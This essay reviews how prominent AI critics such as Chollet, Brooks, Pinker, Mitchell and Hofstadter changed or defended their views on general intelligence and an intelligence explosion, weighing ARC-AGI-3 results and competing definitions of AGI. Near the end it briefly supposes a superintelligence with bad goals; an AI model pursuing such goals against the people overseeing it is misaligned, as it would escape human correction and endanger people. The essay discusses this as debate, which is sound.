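In their January 2026 report, Chollet and his colleagues wrote that AI can reliably automate a task if the model's training covers the subject and a computer can check the answers. They saw this dependence on knowledge as a basic difference from people, whose reasoning, they said, is not tied to knowledge in the same way.

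The critics exaggerate the difference between human and machine reasoning. Human reasoning also depends on familiarity, though perhaps less than machine reasoning does. In a well-known experiment, most people fail a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers, but most solve a puzzle with the same structure when the rule is about who is old enough to drink beer.

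Before any model did well on ARC-AGI-3, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The rise took less than six months. In an analysis that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and the foundation had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

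Chollet's criterion, from December 2024, is that AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with him, now sees invention as the main remaining gap, and *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that ARC-AGI-4 will focus on it. Few ordinary people find it easy to invent new concepts or research programmes, so a test of invention could reveal an important weakness in AI without identifying anything that a typical person can do and AI can't.

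### Whether one mechanism lies behind the breadth

The critics' claim that no single mechanism produces broad ability has held up best. Models' benchmark scores share strong common factors, but many separate mechanisms could produce the same pattern. A single training process could also create many mechanisms, just as natural selection produced both eyes and livers.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found evidence of both shared and separate processes. When the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness, along with others specific to each language. When it added two numbers, one pathway estimated the total while another computed the last digit.

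These findings suggest that the system is a large collection of parts, many of which serve more than one task. If so, the critics who denied that intelligence is one thing were right, but that would not make the system narrow, just as an economy can produce many kinds of goods without a single mechanism for producing them.

### Whether general intelligence has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

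A more careful case had appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, before most of the results above. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argued that general intelligence means sufficient breadth and depth of ability. In their view, it does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman performance. No person would meet all these requirements, yet we call people generally intelligent based on what they say and do. On this view, critics hold machines to a standard they would never apply to people.

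This is a good reply to anyone who treats one silly mistake as decisive. But a person of ordinary intelligence can spend months in a new job and steadily improve, and there is much less evidence that models can do the same. All six models that Epoch AI tried on its staff's work fell short. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called success on ARC impressive and thought Astra's compact notes vindicated his long-standing case for AI that builds explicit models of the world. He said it was unknown how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks whose results are hard to check.

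Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises sceptics for repeatedly moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. They sometimes do, but Forrester's own requirements are modest. Software must pursue goals in different fields by learning skills, working with others and building tools, but Forrester doesn't specify how well.

Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, argues that AI abilities are too uneven to trust such labels. Besides failures like the one over the small kiwis, she cites high scores achieved for the wrong reasons. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its 2021 training cutoff and much worse on later ones. Another network that seemed good at recognising skin cancer was partly relying on rulers, which often appear in photographs of malignant growths.

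Demis Hassabis likewise wants a system to be consistent as well as broad before he will call it AGI. This requirement makes sense for someone who has to rely on a machine. But as a test of whether the machine is intelligent at all, it has the weakness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel identified, because it takes the human pattern of strengths as the standard.

Mitchell also says that people actively seek information, while language models passively predict the next token. The models' training does begin that way, but they no longer have to be passive. Winning an ARC-AGI-3 game requires seeking information, and Astra won in fewer moves than most people.

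Others would stop describing these systems as intelligent beings. Mitchell presents the view of scholars who class language models with writing, libraries and markets, as technologies that give people access to what others have learned. She calls the name "artificial intelligence" the field's original sin. In the 1950s two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, preferred "complex information processing", which does not suggest a person.

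The best argument for changing the name is that it leads people to draw conclusions without evidence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person who reads textbooks and then creates something new. Mitchell observes that nobody could make this argument about a library. The term "AGI" has a similar problem, since Brockman himself now describes it as more of a mission or spiritual concept than a threshold.

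The comparison with a library explains where a model's knowledge comes from, but not what the model can do with it. A library cannot work out the rules of a game that none of its books describe, or prove a theorem that its readers could not. A more neutral name, such as "complex information processor", might prevent some bad arguments about copyright and companionship, but it would not affect Good's argument, because a processor that could design a better one would still start the same cycle of improvement.

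## How the critics changed or defended their views after GPT-3 and ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, critics who had written about Go programs and photo labelling had to account for a program that could write essays and computer code. They could give up their conclusion, keep it for a different reason, or change the date by which they expected general AI. Critics can fairly give a new reason when the evidence is new, but it is a retreat if they don't admit that the evidence contradicts a claim they had committed to earlier.

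### Chollet

In 2017 Chollet denied both that general intelligence exists and that self-improving systems accelerate. By 2019 he had accepted that general intelligence exists as a matter of degree, so one of his largest changes of mind came before GPT-3.

Chollet's case against language models also predates them. His website lists two essays from July 2017. In one he wrote that deep learning could cope only with situations close to its training data, and in the other he predicted that AI would come to combine neural networks with conventional step-by-step programs. His textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, says that the problems he raised in 2017 remain, although models have grown by four or five orders of magnitude. For example, a network trained to add numbers on hundreds of thousands of sums gets nearly all of them right but still makes occasional mistakes, because it estimates each answer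 from similar sums and never learns the exact rule for carrying digits.

Chollet's most quoted remark about language models is that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by "five to 10 years". He said it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, before OpenAI had any reasoning models, and Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted it for TechRadar in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He argued that OpenAI had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that language models had drawn money and talent away from every other approach. Nobody can check the figure, because we cannot observe what the field would have done without ChatGPT. Excitement about language models also attracted funding for a vast number of chips, which other approaches can use.

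On that podcast, Patel asked what Chollet would conclude if a model solved 80% of the ARC puzzles within a year. Chollet said this might well be AGI, but he would want to see it from a model trained only on the basic knowledge the puzzles assume. Six months later, a preview of OpenAI's o3 came close to that score, and passed it when given far more computing power. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump in ability and told people to update their intuitions about AI. He also said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and predicted that it might score below 30% on the next version of the test. The released version of o3 scored far lower than that.

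This was a fair response, because he had named a test in advance, admitted that the result surprised him, and made a new prediction that turned out to be right. o3 also did not meet the stricter condition he had set in June, since its training data included a large part of the internet and ARC's own practice puzzles.

His explanation of the result is more debatable. He suggested that o3 searches through possible solutions written out in words, which would make it the kind of hybrid he had called for in 2017. Researchers at OpenAI described o3 simply as a language model trained with reinforcement learning. If they are right, his claim that language models cannot handle new problems was true only of models that answer without reasoning first, a limit he did not state at the time.

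Chollet left Google in late 2024, and in January 2025 he and Mike Knoop announced Ndea, a company that combines deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that fit a few examples. Although he had recently said that the field was going the wrong way, he told Patel later that year that he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to new problems.

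Chollet has not withdrawn his view of the intelligence explosion. His website, updated since he co-founded Ndea, still lists the 2017 essay with a summary that blames the idea on a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of self-improving systems. Expecting AGI around 2030 is consistent with expecting it to improve only gradually. But he no longer holds that general intelligence does not exist, which was one of the essay's main arguments, so his case now depends much more on bottlenecks and diminishing returns.

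### Brooks and his scorecard

Brooks argued in the 2010s that people mistake a machine's performance for competence, and he applied this argument to language models in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, published in March 2023 just after GPT-4 came out. He wrote that "GPT-n cannot reason" and has no model of the world. He listed some 25 earlier technologies, from 1960s search programs to AlphaGo, that people had taken as signs of imminent human-level AI. He also acknowledged that, having been right to discount all the earlier hype, he was perhaps discounting the latest out of habit.

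He made nine predictions for the years to 2030. One was that it would become easier to write new software that closely resembles existing software. The C compiler written by 16 Claude agents is a good example. Another was that no viable robots would make serious use of GPTs. He also wrote that GPTs would never produce original work by themselves, however large they grew, and that any originality would come from "some other sort of engine attached to them". AI systems have since proved theorems that no human had proved. Whether this refutes him depends on whether reinforcement learning counts as another engine, which he did not specify.

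Brooks has been much more precise about robots and transport. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, many of them in the form "no earlier than" a given year, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, in January 2026, he concluded that they had held up well and that he had, if anything, been a little too optimistic. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he settled seven more ahead of their dates, leaving 19 open.

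| Prediction from 2018 | Date given | Brooks's comment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Arrived in 2023, as language models |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | In laboratories from 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Settled early as correct |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Settled early as correct |
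| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026 | No demonstration yet |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Very slow progress |
| A robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

In grading his predictions, Brooks counts language models as the next big thing "beyond deep learning", but they are deep learning on a larger scale. He admits that he did not foresee them and was lucky with the date. A reader in 2018 would have taken the prediction to mean that something would replace deep learning, and on that reading it has failed so far.

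Taxis raise a similar difficulty. Brooks predicted that no driverless service would take passengers between arbitrary points in a major US city, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo appears to do this already. In January 2025 he introduced a grade called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened early but differ from what people had promised. Waymo is his main example, because its cars rely on remote staff and on gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open. He is right that this matters, particularly for the cost of the service. But the word "driverless" did not clearly exclude remote help, and he created the grade after the apparent counterexample existed. He did accept services with remote help when he judged his prediction about 50 cities, and that prediction still looks likely to hold. Waymo expected to reach about ten cities by the end of 2026 and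 would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

A "no earlier than" forecast also comes true if nothing happens. New technology is usually late, so a forecaster who names distant dates tends to score well without knowing much about any particular machine. Forecasts with both an early and a late limit, such as the one about robot hands, are a better test of judgement.

The scorecard's main weakness as a test of the explosion argument is that it includes no predictions of when a machine will prove a new theorem, write most of a company's software or design a better AI system. Most of its AI predictions concern robots.

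*Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype* quotes a May 2025 post in which Brooks conceded that language models produce far better and more humanlike language than any chatbot of the previous sixty years. In a January 2026 review he added that coding assistants had made real progress in a "high impact, but narrow use field". Programming is narrow compared with everything people do, but it is one of the few skills that a self-improvement loop needs. He also wrote that more training does not necessarily improve language models, but that surrounding them with controls does. His claim about training is hard to reconcile with the large gains on ARC-AGI-3 between OpenAI's July and September 2026 models, which also appeared in the standard setup.

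Brooks has since shifted his emphasis to adoption. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, posted in August 2026, he estimated that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, that software typically needs another twenty or more to spread, and that a technology reshapes the economy only after more than fifty years of wide use. Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, was famous among computer scientists within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think this time is different.

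ChatGPT seems to count against the second figure, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users less than three years after its release. Brooks could answer that using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a business around one, and the small effect of AI coding on software releases supports him. But an intelligence explosion would not have to wait for other businesses to adopt AI. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training finishes, and it needs outside customers mainly to pay for chips.

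Brooks has kept his conclusion and most of his reasons. He has committed himself to forecasts about physical machines, and they have been more accurate than those of many enthusiasts. He has conceded some points about language models but hasn't said what further result would change his mind.

### Pinker and the accelerated Einstein

In 2018 Pinker called superintelligence a muddled notion and said that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world. He defended both views in an exchange with Scott Aaronson, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), published five months before ChatGPT appeared. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and inferred that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He therefore expected no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". He accepted that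 the g factor is a real measure of differences between people, but compared it to horsepower, a meaningful number that does not explain how a car moves.

He also admitted that models like GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what a large network could do. But he thought these models were built only to continue a text and had no way to represent what a speaker intends. He wrote that this was why nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief. His explanation soon failed, because developers trained much the same kind of network to follow instructions and people began using it for both tasks.

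Aaronson conceded that he could not define superintelligence, so he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. (At that speed, a year of thought takes about nine hours and a decade less than four days.) With similar copies of other great minds, people would have little left to do in science except understand and carry out the results. Since a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain, Aaronson concluded that whether superintelligence is possible is an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

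Pinker made two good points in reply, that current AI was not being built to think as Einstein did and that experiments would still limit the speed of science. Aaronson had already allowed for the second by letting his Einstein propose experiments and wait for the results. Pinker also argued, less convincingly, that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold increase in speed would barely help. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, an exhaustive search running a thousand times faster can reach theories only about ten bits more complex, because 2^10 is 1,024. But Einstein did not try theories at random. Aaronson answered that a sped-up copy of Einstein would have his talent for finding the promising ones as well as the extra speed.

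The debate continued the following month in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, where Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define those powers and would recognise them on sight, he argued, but no single physiology provides flight, X-ray vision and cold breath, and taking more steroids will not produce one. Aaronson said this was a different objection, because if we could recognise a superintelligence, then the idea makes sense and the dispute is about whether anyone can build one. Pinker answered that by "incoherent" he meant corresponding to no actual phenomenon. Aaronson replied that nuclear bombs and computers had once corresponded to none either, and that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have mocked the idea of one device that plays music, sends messages, keeps a calendar and does difficult sums.

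Pinker then raised practical doubts. He thought machines were "years if not decades away" from surpassing people at driving, which has a simple goal and only three controls, and he asked readers to multiply that difficulty by every other human task. This assumes each task needs its own engineering effort, which was a natural reading of AI's history up to then. The assumption fits language models badly, because training a single system improved thousands of abilities at once.

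By February 2023 Pinker had tried ChatGPT. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), that he had feared it would spoil a lecture in which he shows that AI lacks common sense. He was relieved when he asked it whether someone alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. was alive at noon, and it replied that this was not specified. Yet eight months after his remark about legal briefs, he suggested that people might stop paying expensive lawyers to draft wills and divorce agreements. He still called AGI "incoherent", like the idea of a "general machine", and said that we would probably always have devices that exceed us at some things and not others.

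Pinker has since been more generous about the models than about the concept. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he accepted that one computer could in theory converse in any language, solve physics problems and drive. In September 2025, he told the economist Tyler Cowen on the Conversations with Tyler episode *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* that the models could do more than he would have guessed, and that his intuitions might be useless at such a scale. He still suspected that they do something humanlike in a very different way from the brain, because a child learns to talk within a few years while a model needs the equivalent of 30,000 years of listening.

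This view of how language models work is reasonable, but even if it is correct, they could still surpass humans. Pinker himself wrote in 2022 that a machine can outdo nature by other means, as an aeroplane does.

In 2026 Pinker argued mainly about the dangers of AI. Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September. Pinker (2026) replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that the dangers are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that live debates are a poor way to find the truth, but called Pinker's public writing about AI dishonourable. Pinker published a longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. A podcast with Michael Shermer, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, followed four days later. Its topics included the meaning of "superintelligence" and the source of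 estimates of the chance of extinction.

Pinker has kept his conclusion but admits that some of his expectations were wrong. His objection has also weakened. He used to argue that the idea of superintelligence made no sense, and he now argues that anyone is very unlikely to build it. Aaronson asked him whether he was predicting that machines would not do everything important better than people for thousands of years, or that they might do so this century but would still be mere tools. Pinker answered with points about cost and incentives but gave no date.

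### Kelly, Cegłowski and Mitchell

Kelly has changed his views the least. In 2017 he denied that intelligence is a single quantity. After ChatGPT appeared, he welcomed the new systems as "universal personal interns", whose work is useful but needs checking. In 2025 he wrote that we should speak of AIs in the plural, since each has its own strengths and quirks, and he proposed a "periodic table" of the elements of cognition. This is his 2017 theory in more detail. It describes the uneven abilities of current models well, but it did not lead him to expect that one model would combine so many of the elements. It also allows any mixture of abilities, so almost any machine would fit it.

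Cegłowski turned to crewed spaceflight, and in his best-known essays since 2023 he attacks plans for Mars and NASA's return to the Moon. In his 2016 talk he made few claims that language models could disprove, and the recipe he described, simple networks and huge amounts of data, is largely how developers later built GPT-3. He was already worried about surveillance then, so it would be wrong to accuse him of taking up social harm after losing an argument about capability.

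Mitchell argued in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* that human-level AI was very far off, because machines lacked common sense and could not form abstract concepts. In a *New York Times* essay that year, she also rejected the idea of a superintelligent machine pursuing a foolish goal, because she doubted that anything so intelligent could lack common sense. In June 2023, she and Yann LeCun argued at the Munk Debate in Toronto against the proposition that AI research poses an existential threat.

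She has become less dismissive of the models themselves. In 2023 she and David Krakauer wrote that researchers were divided on whether language models understand anything, and that the models might call for a new concept of understanding. In 2025 she and several colleagues gave leading models simple puzzles in the style of ARC and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the answer. On text versions of the puzzles, o3 was about as accurate as people, but its stated rules relied on accidental features of the grids more often than people's did, so accuracy alone would have overstated how humanlike it was.

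After warning that programs find shortcuts, Mitchell refined her view by designing an experiment that could have shown the warning to be out of date.

### Hofstadter's reversal and Barak's path

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and supervised Mitchell's doctorate, was one of the best-known sceptics of mainstream AI. In the book he guessed that only a generally intelligent program would be able to beat everyone at chess. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong in 1997. In 2018 he still wrote in *The Atlantic* that Google Translate processed text without understanding it. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 was "clueless about being clueless". For example, it gave a world record for crossing the English Channel on foot when asked for one.

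A year later he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that machines as intelligent as people were too far off to worry about, but now felt that they might soon leave humanity behind. ChatGPT had also made him doubt his belief that a network whose signals travel only forwards, without loops, could not do anything resembling thought.

Hofstadter's fear of AI predates his 2023 reversal. Mitchell's 2019 book opens with him telling Google engineers in 2014 that their work terrified him, because shallow tricks might turn out to reproduce what he most valued in human minds. Aaronson reports that at the time of the 2022 emails, Hofstadter was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but also terrified of what its successors would become. In 2023 he mainly revised his timescale, along with his view of how simple a thinking machine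 could be.

Hofstadter's change of mind is impressive because he had to give up a theory he had held for decades, but it is weak evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen. He was reacting to the same conversations everyone else could read, and he did not estimate how fast machines could improve one another. He also kept criticising the machines' writing. In July 2023 he complained in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4 had written in his name was nothing like his own prose.

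Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of Chollet's essay in 2017, took leave from Harvard in January 2024 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. The move was largely consistent with his 2017 blog post, which already contained most of the reasons for it. He wrote that if the question was whether to worry about technology with unpredictable and possibly very bad effects, he was "with the alarmists". He saw a "nontrivial chance" that humanity would create something that might eventually destroy it, and wanted research on verifying that computer systems, including AI, behave within set limits. But he objected to treating algorithms as a new species, which he compared to explaining the weather by the moods of gods.

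At OpenAI he worked on training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. In January 2025 he published six thoughts on AI safety, arguing that we should aim for systems that reliably comply with reasonable instructions rather than ones that love humanity. He also thought that humanity could survive a superintelligence with bad goals if other powerful systems were on its side. He was now treating superintelligence as something to plan for, whereas in 2017 he had doubted that "intelligence" was a helpful focus. His estimate of what AI could become had grown, but he still preferred to treat it as an engineering problem.

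### Refinement or retreat

Critics have most often moved from saying "impossible" to saying "not by this method". Chollet can fairly say that he held both views in 2017. The second is a much narrower claim, though, and someone who expects another method to reach AGI within five years has little reason to reassure people who fear it. Critics must also define the method and keep to that definition, or no success could ever refute the claim.

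Criticism has also shifted from conceptual objections to practical bottlenecks. Brooks now stresses deployment, and newer sceptics such as Naam and Lambert begin with the cost and difficulty of each further improvement. Pinker and Chollet have mostly changed which of their old arguments they emphasise, rather than their position. Even so, critics who argue that a shortage of chips or experiments will slow an intelligence explosion concede that the idea makes sense. The shift has been good for the debate, since people can measure bottlenecks.

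There is less evidence than the critics' opponents suggest that the critics shifted from questioning AI's capabilities to warning about its social harms. Chollet was already warning in March 2018 that companies would use AI to manipulate people. In his 2022 letters, Pinker listed mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception as the real dangers. These worries may well deserve more attention than they get, but they aren't evidence about whether machines will design better machines.

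The critics differed most in how willing they were to make claims that could be proved wrong. Chollet built a test and Brooks published dated predictions, so both have had to explain particular results in public. Pinker and Kelly mostly defended claims about the meaning of words, which a new machine can make look weak but can't refute. Aaronson noted in 2022 that Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander, two other opponents in the debate, had placed concrete bets on what AI could do by 2030. He was struck that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric.
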